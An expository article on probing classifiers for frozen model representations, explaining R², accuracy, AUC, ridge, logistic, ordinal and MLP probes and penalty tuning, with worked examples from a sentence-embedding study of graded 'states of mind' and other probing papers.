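# Linear and shallow nonlinear probes on frozen representations: what R² and accuracy can and cannot show

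## What a probe is and what its scores measure

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a label from the internal activations of a larger model. The label usually comes from people, and might be the part of speech of a word, the tense of a sentence, or the sentiment of a review. Researchers train probes because activations are long lists of numbers with no evident meaning, and a probe that can predict a familiar property from them gives at least some idea of what information the larger model carries. Probes are easy to run and take little compute, but their scores are harder to interpret than they look because the same R² or accuracy can have different causes.

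### From a sentence to a score

A probing experiment starts with an already trained model, such as a language model. The language model processes a sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, then updates these vectors at each layer using information from other tokens. The experimenter chooses a layer and records the vectors there.

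A layer of the model yields one vector per token, while a label such as sentiment belongs to the whole sentence. The experimenter therefore pools the token vectors, either by averaging them or by keeping the one at a single position, often the last token. The pooled vector is the sentence's frozen representation, called frozen because the large model's weights stay fixed throughout. Pooling can lose information, so a low score may reflect the pooling rather than a lack of information in the layer.

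Next comes the probe. The experimenter trains it on pairs of frozen representations and labels, and scores it on pairs held back from the training. A linear probe for a numerical label computes

ŷ = w·h + b

where h is the frozen representation, w a list of weights (one for each coordinate of h), b a constant and ŷ the prediction. For a label with seven classes the probe has seven such weighted sums, and its answer is the class with the largest. An MLP probe passes h through one or two layers of nonlinear units before the final sum.

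Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this more formally. He writes f for the large model, f_l(x) for its representation of input x at layer l, and g for the probe, which maps f_l(x) to an estimate of some property z. One dataset trains f, and another, labeled with z, trains g. The two datasets can be unrelated. In his example, f classifies the sentiment of a text and g predicts parts of speech. The score depends on f, g and both datasets, so "the R² of this model" is shorthand for the R² of a particular combination of them. Using a different probe or collecting other sentences will give a different score for the same model.

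Belinkov dates the first probes to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed "linear classifier probes" for the intermediate layers of computer vision models, while several groups did much the same with sentence representations.

### R² for numerical labels

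When the label is a number, the usual score is R². Write yᵢ for the labels of the test examples, ȳ for their mean and ŷᵢ for the predictions. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R² is one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the mean. An R² of 1 means the probe made no error, and an R² of 0 means it did no better than predicting the mean.

For least-squares regression with a constant term, R² equals the squared correlation between predictions and labels when the probe is scored on the data used to fit it. On held-out data, the two can differ. Suppose a probe predicts −1, 0 and 1 for three held-out sentences with labels −4, 0 and 4. The predictions lie on a perfect straight line with the labels, so the correlation is 1. But the errors are 3, 0 and 3 in size, and their squares add up to 18, while the squared deviations of the labels from their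 mean of 0 add up to 32. So R² = 1 − 18/32 ≈ 0.44. R² is low because the predictions vary much less than the labels. Ridge regression, the standard linear probe for numerical labels, tends to produce this kind of error because its penalty on large weights pulls predictions towards the mean. Readers can't detect this error if a paper reports only a correlation.

R² is negative when the probe's squared error exceeds that of always guessing the mean of the test labels. With the same three labels (−4, 0 and 4), predictions of 4, 0 and −4 have a squared error of 128 and an R² of −3. Predictions of 6, 10 and 14 have a correlation of 1 with the labels but an R² below −8, because each is off by 10. A probe that has learned nothing should be expected to have a slightly negative R², because it predicts the mean of the *training* labels, and the mean of the *test* labels always fits the test labels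 at least as well. With about 500 training sentences and 127 test sentences, its expected R² is roughly −0.01.

The square root of 1 − R² gives a probe's typical error as a fraction of the standard deviation of the labels. A probe with an R² of 0.75 explains three quarters of the variance, but its typical error is still half the standard deviation.

Because of its denominator, R² also depends on how spread out the test labels are. If an experimenter adds many sentences from both extremes of a scale, the denominator grows, and R² can rise even though the typical error in scale points stays the same, so R² values from different sets of sentences are not directly comparable.

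### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC for classes

When labels are classes, accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe assigns to the annotated class. It is misleading when some classes are much larger than others. If 70 of 100 test sentences belong to one class and the other 30 are spread evenly over six more, a probe that always predicts the largest class has an accuracy of 0.70. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each class, so that every class has the same weight. The same probe is right on every sentence in one class and wrong on every sentence in the other six, so its balanced accuracy is 1/7, or about 0.14.

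Weighted F1 is another common score. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the probe's assignments to the class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's examples that the probe assigns to it. Weighted F1 averages the F1 values of all classes in proportion to class size, so large classes dominate it much as they dominate accuracy.

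AUC, or "area under the curve", is primarily a measure for two classes. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for a positive answer changes. Equivalently, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe output than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranking of the outputs, so it can be perfect while accuracy is poor. For example, if two positives get outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 and two negatives get 0.7 and 0.6, the AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 labels all four as positive and the accuracy is 0.5. With more than two classes, experimenters have to average over pairs of classes or over each class against the rest, and papers should state which.

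In their usual form, these class scores ignore any order among the classes. For example, two probes might each classify 112 of 140 sentences correctly, with 20 sentences in each of seven ordered tiers. The first probe makes four mistakes in every tier, each placing a sentence in a neighbouring tier. The second gets tiers two to six entirely right, but puts 14 of the lowest sentences in the highest tier and 14 of the highest in the lowest. Both probes have an accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 0.80. With the tiers numbered from 1 to 7, however, R² is 0.95 for the first probe and −0.80 for the second. Accuracy and balanced accuracy hide this large difference because they count a miss by one tier the same as a miss by six.

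A confusion matrix shows the difference. It is a table with a row for each annotated class and a column for each predicted class, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and near misses lie next to it. The average distance in tiers between label and prediction summarizes the difference in one number per probe (0.2 for the first, 1.2 for the second).

### Decodable, linearly decodable, used

Belinkov notes that researchers describe a good probing score in terms of the "quality" of the representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms precisely. Much of the confusion goes away if we distinguish three claims that a score might be used to support.

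The weakest claim is that the label is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the frozen representation on new examples. A test score supports this claim if it is clearly above what a probe could reach without any relevant information. The representation is a function of the text, so it cannot contain more information about the label than the text does. If a reader could assign the label from the sentence, the probing result shows only that the representation keeps enough of that information for the probe to use.

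A stronger claim is that the label is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to decode it. A successful linear probe shows that the label varies along a direction in the space of representations. A failed one shows little about decodability in general, because some labels can be decoded only by a nonlinear probe. Suppose two coordinates each take the value 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is "yes" when the two values agree. The "yes" cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the "no" cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For any choice of weights, the weighted sums cancel within each class, so the average output is the constant b for both classes and no threshold can separate them. An MLP probe with two hidden units can, since the absolute value of the sum of the two coordinates is 2 when they agree and 0 when they differ.

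The third claim is that the model uses the information. No probing score, however high, supports this claim on its own. As Belinkov stresses, the probe is trained separately from the model, and the model's original task plays no part in training the probe once the representations have been recorded. Suppose one coordinate at some layer matches the label exactly, but every later weight that multiplies it is zero. A linear probe on that layer can reach an R² of 1, even though changing the coordinate would not change the model's output. Real networks rarely contain such a clear case, but a property can be present in the activations because it correlates with something else that the model needs.

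A linear probe may be safer than a more complex one, but it can still find features that the network does not use, as in the constructed case above. Belinkov cites Hupkes and colleagues for the concern that a more complex probe risks inferring such features. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on auditing clinical prediction models, calls linear probes and related methods "primarily diagnostic". These methods test whether an attribute is present in the activations but do not make the model's prediction pass through it.

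### A worked example: scoring states of mind

A recent study of graded "states of mind" is a small example with all of these parts. It uses 636 short English sentences, each labeled with a score from −5 to 5 and one of seven ordered tiers. The tiers run from despair and self-blame, through fear, anger, courage, growth and clear reasoning, to a serene sense of unity. "I can't stop blaming myself for what happened" belongs to the lowest tier, "I can see the pattern beneath the surface" to the sixth, and "Love doesn't ask why; it simply shines" to the seventh. The dataset was built for the study, and a single annotator assigned all the scores and tiers by hand. There is no second set of ratings from which to estimate the noise in the first. The paper presents the labels as an operational framework, not a clinical or diagnostic measure.

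Each sentence has five frozen representations. Four come from sentence-embedding models, which are trained to turn a sentence into one vector so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The fifth comes from the residual stream (the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to) of a decoder-only model, which generates text token by token. The difference matters for the third claim because a sentence-embedding model has no layers after its vector that could use what a probe finds there, so "use" can only refer to what people do with the vector. In the decoder-only model, "use" can also refer to what later layers do with the information.

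An earlier version of the paper covered only three sentence-embedding models, called the score "energy" and the tiers "cognitive", and named the lowest tier "Shadow". The current version adds two representations and refers to states of mind. It concludes that simple probes recover both the score and the tier from all five representations. The detailed figures below are for the three models in the earlier version. Each is an average over 30 random splits of the sentences, with 80 per cent used for training and 20 per cent for testing.

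| Measure | bge-large-en-v1.5 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² for the score | 0.808 | 0.750 | 0.671 |
| Mean squared error for the score | 1.824 | 2.373 | 3.118 |
| Accuracy for the tier | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.717 |
| Weighted F1 for the tier | 0.766 | 0.764 | 0.703 |

The two score rows come from ridge regression and the two tier rows from logistic regression, so every figure in the table comes from a linear probe. A small MLP probe raises the R² by two or three hundredths and does not raise the accuracy. The linear figures are strong evidence that the score is linearly decodable, but they look more ordinary in scale points. The best linear probe has a typical error of 1.35 points (the square root of its mean squared error, 1.824), which is more than an eighth of the whole scale. The typical error for all-mpnet-base-v2 is 1.54 points, half the standard deviation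 of the labels, as an R² of 0.75 implies.

A related paper, which uses the same seven-tier spectrum and several of the same sentences as this study, shows how much the spread of the labels affects R². Its ridge probe on the same bge model has almost the same mean squared error (1.817 against 1.824) but a lower R² (0.784 against 0.808). For all-mpnet-base-v2, the squared error is lower than in the table (2.182 against 2.373), yet R² is also lower, at 0.741. Dividing each squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the labels, which is about 9.5 in the first study and about 8.4 in the related paper. R² was therefore lower because the labels or the selection of sentences had changed, not because the probes were worse. The related paper also gives a ridge R² of 0.757 for an embedding model from the Qwen family, between its figures for bge and all-mpnet-base-v2.

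The ranking of the three models is more reliable for the score than for the tiers. bge leads all-mpnet-base-v2 by almost 0.06 in R² on the score, but by only 0.005 in accuracy on the tiers, which is less than one sentence in a test set of 127. The paper reports weighted F1 in two tables, both averaged over 30 splits, and bge leads by 0.002 in one and 0.015 in the other. I would not draw any conclusion from the order of those two models on the tier task. MiniLM is behind them on both tasks.

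To check whether the scores were a product of chance, the study shuffled the labels among the sentences 200 times, refitting and retesting the probe after each shuffle. No shuffle matched the R² or the weighted F1 of the real labels for any of the three models, which gives p-values below 0.005. This rules out the idea that a linear probe could reach such scores on labels unconnected with the text, but it doesn't show which property of the text the probe picks up. Sentences in the top tier are full of words like "stillness" and "awareness", and a shuffle breaks the link between label and vocabulary along with every other link, so the probe could be relying on vocabulary alone.

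### Errors between neighbours, and two labels that are nearly one

In the bge model's confusion matrix, drawn from one representative split, most errors are next to the diagonal. The probe confuses the fourth tier (Activation) with the fifth (Growth), and the fifth with the sixth (Clarity), but rarely confuses tiers that are far apart. The other models show a similar pattern. If the test set held 127 sentences, an accuracy of 0.779 would mean about 28 errors. A seven-by-seven table has 42 cells off the diagonal, 12 of which pair neighbouring tiers, so if errors were spread evenly over the 42 cells, 29 per cent would be between neighbouring tiers.

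Logistic regression treats the seven tiers as unordered classes. When it nonetheless confuses neighbouring tiers more often than distant ones, sentences from neighbouring tiers must be harder to tell apart in the representation, which is decent evidence for something like a spectrum. Part of the pattern could also come from the annotator, who will have hesitated most at the borders between tiers.

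The paper treats the score and the tier as two attributes and counts success on both as consistent support. How far they are two depends on whether the tiers are simply bins of the score. The related paper prints roughly a hundred example sentences, most of them with both labels, and their ranges can be compared:

| Tier | Lowest score among the examples | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | −4.80 | −4.50 |
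| Striving | −4.42 | −1.81 |
| Conflict | −2.45 | −0.50 |
| Activation | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Growth | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| Clarity | 2.40 | 2.69 |
| Unity | 2.75 | 4.60 |

Only the Striving and Conflict tiers overlap in these examples. The other tiers cover separate, ordered ranges of the scale, so a sentence's score nearly determines its tier. The earlier paper may have scored sentences somewhat differently, given the difference in label variance, but it would be surprising if the relation between the two labels had been very different.

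The R² and the accuracy are not independent evidence that the annotated spectrum is real, because one person placed each sentence on one scale and recorded the placement as both a score and a tier. Whatever makes the score predictable, whether state of mind, word choice or the annotator's habits, will also make the tier predictable.

The two probes still don't do exactly the same thing. The ridge probe's typical error of 1.35 points is larger than the entire range of Activation, and larger than the distance from the middle of Activation to the middle of Growth. Cutting its predictions into seven intervals would therefore probably confuse the middle tiers far more often than an accuracy of 0.78 allows. The tier probe has seven sets of weights, and it very likely uses differences between the groups of sentences, perhaps in subject or phrasing, that do not lie along the one direction that predicts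 the score.

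## Fitting ridge, logistic and small MLP probes

In the states-of-mind study described above, *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) fits ridge regression to the score, multinomial logistic regression to the tiers, and a small MLP to each. All three probes need weight regularization because a frozen representation often has more coordinates than there are labeled sentences. The regularization strength can change a test score by several points, enough to create or hide a difference between a linear and a nonlinear probe.

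### Ridge regression

Put the frozen representations of the training sentences into a matrix X, with one row per sentence and one column per coordinate, and their scores into a column y. Subtract the mean from y and from every column of X, so that the constant b drops out and escapes the penalty. Ridge regression finds the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training sentences. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that the experimenter chooses. The minimum has an exact formula,

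w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, credits this solution to Hoerl and Kennard, who proposed it in 1970.

In a small example with one coordinate and four sentences, x = −1, −1, 1, 1 and the scores are y = −2, 0, 0, 2. Both have a mean of zero, and XᵀX and Xᵀy are both 4. Without a penalty, the weight is 4/4 = 1. The predictions are −1, −1, 1, 1, each off by 1, so the squared error is 4. The total sum of squares is 8, so the training R² is 0.50. With a ridge penalty of λ = 4, the weight is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, the squared error rises to 5, and the training R² falls to 0.375. The correlation between predictions and scores is 0.71 in both cases. A penalty is meant to improve predictions for new sentences, and it can never raise the training R².

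With many coordinates, the penalty acts differently on different directions. Write X = UDVᵀ, the singular value decomposition. The columns of V are the principal directions: the sentences vary most along the first, the second has the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The number d_j on the diagonal of D measures the spread along direction j, and d_j² is the sum of the squared positions of the sentences along it. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the ridge weights by substituting this decomposition into the formula above. V and U pass through the inverse, and what remains is

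w = V(D² + λI)⁻¹DUᵀy

The matrix in the middle is diagonal, so ridge scales each direction separately. It multiplies the ordinary least squares fitted values along direction j by d_j²/(d_j² + λ). In the four-sentence case, d² and λ are both 4, so the factor is one half. With λ = 10, directions with d² of 1,000, 10 and 0.1 keep 99, 50 and 1 per cent of their least squares fit.

Ridge regression therefore predicts a label better when it varies along the directions in which the representations vary most. If a label depends on a direction in which the representations hardly differ, a ridge probe with a large λ will predict the label poorly even though it is linearly decodable.

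Hastie also gives a Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression. Suppose the label noise has variance σ², and the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The ridge weights are then the posterior mean when λ = σ²/τ². Noisier labels need a larger penalty, so a λ that suits one set of labels may be wrong for another set on the same sentences.

### More coordinates than sentences

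The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) introduces ridge regression with medical studies in which genes far outnumber patients, so XᵀX has no inverse and least squares has no unique solution. Probes on sentence embeddings often have the same problem. The bge model's vectors have 1,024 coordinates and those of all-mpnet-base-v2 have 768, while training on 80 per cent of 636 sentences gives a probe only about 509 examples.

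Suppose a linear probe with no constant term is fitted to one sentence, which has coordinates (1, 1) and a score of 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all fit that score exactly. For a new sentence at (1, 0) they predict 2, 1 and 5, and the training data give no reason to prefer one of these predictions. Ridge regression with a penalty λ > 0 has a single solution, in which both weights equal 2/(2 + λ). As λ approaches zero, the weights approach (1, 1), which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

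When the representation has more coordinates than there are training sentences, an unpenalized linear probe can usually fit any set of training scores perfectly, so a training R² of 1 is not evidence that the representation encodes what the scores measure.

A penalty also helps when sentences outnumber coordinates by a modest margin. Hastie simulated 100 examples with 54 coordinates from a linear model whose true weights would explain 77 per cent of the variance. The least-squares weights were unbiased but highly variable. Ridge brought them much closer to the true weights and predicted better. The MiniLM model, with 384 coordinates and 509 training sentences, is in a similar position. Least squares is typically at its worst when there are about as many sentences as coordinates, because an exact fit is then only just possible and may require very large weights.

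### Multinomial logistic regression

The linear probe's weighted sums for the seven tiers, z_k = w_k·h + b_k, are known as logits. The softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss for a training sentence is −log p, where p is the probability of its annotated class. This is 0.41 if the annotated class is the first, 1.41 if it is the second, and 2.41 if it is the third. The probe minimizes the average loss over the training sentences plus a penalty on the squared weights.

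Without the penalty, the loss may have no minimum. Multiplying all the weights and constants by ten, so that the logits become 20, 10 and 0, leaves the predicted class the same but raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.99995. If that class is correct, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.00005. When some set of weights classifies every training sentence correctly, larger multiples of those weights always reduce the loss, so the weights grow without limit. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labeled activations of large language models are often nearly separable in this way, and uses a ridge penalty to keep the solution finite. With more coordinates than sentences, separation is almost guaranteed whatever the labels are.

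Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, so a solver approaches the solution step by step, and where it stops can affect the result. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, probed seven embedding models for language learners' proficiency. They raised the iteration limit in the scikit-learn library from 100 to 1,000, but the fit still often failed to converge on the two larger Qwen models. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) instead describes making 15 passes through the training data with Adam, a standard gradient method, and keeping the weights from the pass with the best validation accuracy. Such a probe is also linear, but its weights depend on the learning rate and the stopping point.

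Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, fit classification probes with ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution and needs no iteration. They represent each class by a column of zeros and ones, fit all the columns at once, and predict the class with the largest output. This is fast enough to probe every layer of 25 models, but the outputs are not probabilities and can fall below 0 or above 1.

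### What ordinal regression does with ordered tiers

The softmax loss depends only on the probability of the annotated class, so training does not favour near misses over distant ones. If a probe gives the correct tier a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 whether the other 0.9 goes to the neighbouring tier or to the opposite end of the scale. The probe also has to learn seven separate sets of weights, from an average of 73 training sentences per tier in Zhao's data, and a sentence in the second tier does little to help it recognise sentences in the third.

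Ridge regression on the tier numbers 1 to 7 uses the order, but it treats all the steps between tiers as equal. Ordinal regression uses the order without that assumption. It computes one score s = w·h and learns six increasing thresholds θ₁ to θ₆. The probability of being in tier k or below is

P(tier ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − θ_k))

and the probability of tier k itself is the difference between two neighbouring values. With three classes and thresholds at −1 and 1, a score of 0 gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, and a score of 2 gives 0.05, 0.22 and 0.73. For that second sentence, the loss would be 1.51 if the middle class were correct and 3.05 if the lowest were, so a more distant miss costs more. The gaps between thresholds can be unequal, which lets a narrow tier sit between two wide ones.

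The drawback of ordinal regression is that all the tiers must lie along one direction. If fearful and angry sentences differ mainly in some way unrelated to the overall scale, ordinal regression, unlike logistic regression, can't use that difference.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan fitted all three linear probes to learner essays with five ordered levels, from A1 to a merged top level. One of their measures is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalizes a miss by the square of its distance. The other is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 values of the classes, which ignores distance. These are the results at the best layer for two of their models:

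| Probe | Kappa, Qwen3-0.6B | Macro F1, Qwen3-0.6B | Kappa, Qwen3-8B | Macro F1, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.682 | 0.474 | 0.677 | 0.467 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.677 | 0.487 | 0.692 | 0.468 |
| Logistic regression | 0.660 | 0.549 | 0.728 | 0.569 |

On the smaller model, the two probes that use the order of the levels are slightly better at avoiding predictions far from the true level, while logistic regression is clearly better at predicting the exact level. On the larger model, logistic regression is better on both measures. Ignoring the order did little harm here, perhaps because the training set had about 4,800 essays. With only 509 sentences, ordinal regression's extra assumption is more likely to help.

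Zhao does not fit an ordinal probe. If an ordinal probe were much less accurate than logistic regression, that would support the earlier suggestion that the tier probe uses differences off the main scale.

### MLP probes

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

ŷ = v·ReLU(Ah + a) + c

The matrix A and the list a produce one weighted sum per hidden unit. ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, and v and c combine the results into a prediction. For classification, the probe has one such output per class and passes them through the softmax. The probe would be linear without ReLU, because the two steps would reduce to a single weighted sum. Two hidden units with ReLU are enough to compute the absolute value needed in the example of the two agreeing coordinates, since |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s).

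The experimenter trains the probe by gradient descent from random starting weights, minimizing squared error for scores or softmax loss for classes.

The width is the number of hidden units. Li and Subramani use 64. *Beyond task performance* (Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues, 2026) uses 256 to predict acoustic features such as loudness from embeddings of animal sounds. Zhao's tier probe has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan describe a hidden layer as wide as the embedding, but they also report using scikit-learn's default parameters, which set the width to 100 units. For an embedding with 1,024 coordinates, the probe would have about a million parameters on the first reading and about a hundred thousand on the second.

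Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step, which has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. Li and Subramani use a decay of 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001. In the usual implementation, this shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000 per step, or about 10 per cent over 10,000 steps if nothing else changes it. These settings therefore constrain the weights only weakly in a short training run.

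Dropout sets a random share φ of the units to zero at each training step and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − φ). This keeps the probe from relying heavily on any single unit. Hastie shows that dropout on the inputs of a linear regression is a form of ridge regression. If the inputs are standardized, the equivalent λ is n·φ/(1 − φ), where n is the number of examples. Nolasco and colleagues use φ = 0.2, which in the linear case would correspond to λ = 0.25n and would shrink the weights for uncorrelated inputs to 80 per cent of their least-squares values. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives the general rule that, for orthogonal features scaled to a sum of squares of one, ridge divides each least-squares weight by 1 + λ.

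Early stopping ends training when the loss on a validation set stops improving. Nolasco and colleagues allow 20 passes without improvement, and at most 100 in all. The weights start small and grow during training, so stopping early keeps them small. In a probe with weak weight decay and no dropout, early stopping is probably the main protection against overfitting. The validation sentences must come from the training data, so with only 509 training sentences, setting aside a fifth leaves about 407 to learn from.

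Ridge regression gives the same weights every time, and so does penalized logistic regression if it converges. An MLP probe's result depends on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two MLP probes with the same data and settings but different seeds will end with different weights and somewhat different test scores. Experimenters should train with several seeds and average the scores, because picking the best seed on the test set raises the score for reasons unrelated to the representation.

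MLP probes can also train badly. On the Gemma embedding model, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's MLP regressor had a best kappa of 0.415, compared with 0.659 for ridge regression. An MLP can reproduce any linear probe almost exactly, so such a shortfall must come from the training or the settings and is not evidence that the embeddings lack the information.

The reported settings of these four studies differ in almost every respect:

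| Study | Linear probe | Ridge penalty | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Ridge on 0/1 labels | 0.01 | 64 units, weight decay 0.01, early stopping |
| Nolasco and colleagues | Ridge | Not stated | 256 units, dropout 0.2, early stopping |
| Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan | Ridge, ordinal, logistic | 1 | One hidden layer, up to 1,000 iterations |
| Zhao | Ridge, logistic | Not stated | 128 and 64 units for the tiers |

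### Counting parameters

The table below gives each probe's number of parameters for a representation with 768 coordinates, such as that of all-mpnet-base-v2. The last column divides this number by the 509 training sentences.

| Probe | Parameters | Per training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 769 | 1.5 |
| Ordinal regression, seven tiers | 774 | 1.5 |
| Logistic regression, seven tiers | 5,383 | 10.6 |
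| MLP with 64 hidden units, one output | 49,281 | 96.8 |
| MLP with 128 and 64 hidden units, seven outputs | 107,143 | 210.5 |

Ridge regression has one weight per coordinate and a constant, and logistic regression has seven times as many parameters. The smaller MLP has 768 × 64 weights into the hidden layer, 64 hidden-layer constants, 64 output weights and one output constant. Nearly all of an MLP probe's parameters are in its first layer, so the probe's size depends mainly on the hidden layer's width and the dimension of the representation.

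Every probe in the table, even the simplest, has more parameters than there are training sentences. But the parameter count is a poor measure of a probe's flexibility, because the penalty removes much of that flexibility. For ridge regression, statisticians use the effective number of parameters, which is the sum of d_j²/(d_j² + λ) over all directions. In the four-sentence case, it is 1 without a penalty and 0.5 with λ = 4. A ridge probe with 768 weights and a large λ may have fewer than 50 effective parameters. MLP probes have no equally simple formula, which is one reason researchers still disagree about how expressive a probe should be.

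### Standardizing features

A ridge penalty depends on the units of the coordinates. If one coordinate's values were ten times larger, the probe would need only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, and the penalty on that weight would be a hundred times smaller. Ridge therefore shrinks the contributions of coordinates with large values less, regardless of how well they predict the label.

Activation scale can differ greatly between language models. Li and Subramani report that activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000 in absolute value, while those of Llama-3-8B stay around 30 to 40. A λ that suits one model can be far too weak or too strong for the other.

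The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gao and colleagues do this so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the tuning, and they replace a standard deviation of zero with one to avoid dividing by zero. But standardizing also gives a coordinate that barely varies, and may contain mostly noise, the same spread as the others. The coordinates of sentence embeddings tend to have similar scales already, so leaving them unstandardized may work just as well. An experimenter can try both and compare the validation scores.

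### Choosing the penalty inside the training data

Every quantity that a probe learns from data should come from the training sentences, including the means, the standard deviations and λ. For one split, the procedure is:

1. Set the test sentences aside.
2. Divide the remaining sentences into a fitting part and a validation part, or into several folds for cross-validation.
3. Compute the means and standard deviations on the fitting part, and apply them to both parts.
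4. Fit a probe for each candidate λ, and keep the λ with the best validation score.
5. Standardize again using all the training sentences, refit with the chosen λ, and score the test sentences once.

Candidate values of λ usually go up in powers of ten, and if the best one is at the end of the list, the list is too short. Trying many values takes little compute for ridge regression because, as Hastie notes, one singular value decomposition gives the weights for every λ. He also recommends leave-one-out cross-validation, which is especially efficient for ridge and needs no separate validation set. *Fractional ridge regression* (2020) instead describes each solution by how much the penalty shrinks the length of the weight vector, which is easier to compare between datasets than λ. In the four-sentence case, λ = 4 corresponds to a fraction of 0.5.

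Values of λ from different papers may not be comparable either. Hastie adds the penalty to the sum of the squared errors, whereas Gao and colleagues add theirs to the average loss. In their version, λ must shrink as the number of sentences grows to keep the penalty equally strong relative to the summed loss. Gao and colleagues fit on 64 per cent of the data, validate on 16 per cent and test on the remaining 20 per cent. Before refitting on the training and validation data together, they multiply the chosen λ by 64/80 to make this adjustment. Scikit-learn's logistic regression uses a setting called C instead, and a larger C means a weaker penalty.

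Computing the means on all the sentences leaks only a little information from the test set. Choosing settings by their test scores is worse, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. This advantage grows with the number of settings tried, so it usually favours an MLP, which has many more settings than a ridge probe. Choosing a layer by test score has the same effect. Zhao picked layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B after a preliminary sweep whose criteria included how decodable the score was. If the sweep used the same 636 sentences, the probe's score for that representation is slightly too high. Gao and colleagues avoid this by picking the layer with the best validation accuracy.

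### Why a badly tuned linear probe makes a comparison unfair

Gao and colleagues tested how much tuning λ improves a logistic probe, using six language models and six binary datasets. Their baseline fixed λ at one over the number of training examples, which is scikit-learn's default. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on average over all layers, and by 3.08 points at the best layer. On a dataset of hate speech, it raised Qwen-32B's average accuracy over all layers from 66.3 to 74.0 per cent. Tuning made no real difference at that model's best layer on a dataset of statements about cities, where both probes were close to 99 per cent accurate.

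They also tested xRFM, a nonlinear method. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 86.37 per cent, against 86.64 for the tuned linear probe. The untuned probe's average works out at 83.56. Comparing xRFM only with the untuned probe would have shown a nonlinear advantage of 2.8 points, and might have led to the conclusion that the concepts were partly encoded nonlinearly. The tuned probe's accuracy shows that this advantage came from the untuned probe's penalty.

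Something similar may have happened in the study of learner essays. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan found that linear probes got worse in the later layers of Qwen3-4B, and suggested that the model turns a linear representation of proficiency into a nonlinear one around layer 25. They used a ridge penalty of 1 for every model and layer. The table gives the average kappa over all layers for ridge regression and logistic regression. It omits Gemma because the paper prints identical figures for that model's ordinal and logistic probes.

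| Model | Coordinates | Ridge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| E5-Large | 1,024 | 0.588 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Llama-8B | 4,096 | 0.486 | 0.583 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.459 | 0.534 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.531 | 0.683 |

Ridge regression matches or beats logistic regression at 1,024 coordinates, but is slightly behind at 2,560 and well behind at 4,096. A weak ridge penalty would explain this gap, whereas a nonlinear encoding alone would not, because both probes are linear. With about 4,800 training essays, 4,096 coordinates is close to the point where least-squares weights are largest, and the ridge probe's predictions sometimes fell outside the range of the levels. I think the fixed penalty is the likelier explanation for much of the decline in the ridge scores, and tuning λ for each layer would test this.

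A fixed penalty can also be too strong. Zhao gives no value of λ and does not mention standardizing, but reports a total variance, summed over all coordinates, of 0.498 for bge and 0.181 for Qwen2.5-3B. With 509 training sentences, the vectors vary along at most 508 directions, and the average d² over those directions is roughly equal to the total variance. If the ridge probe used scikit-learn's default of λ = 1 without standardizing, a direction with average d² would keep 33 per cent of its least-squares fit for bge and 15 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. After standardization, the same λ would leave more than 99 per cent in both cases.

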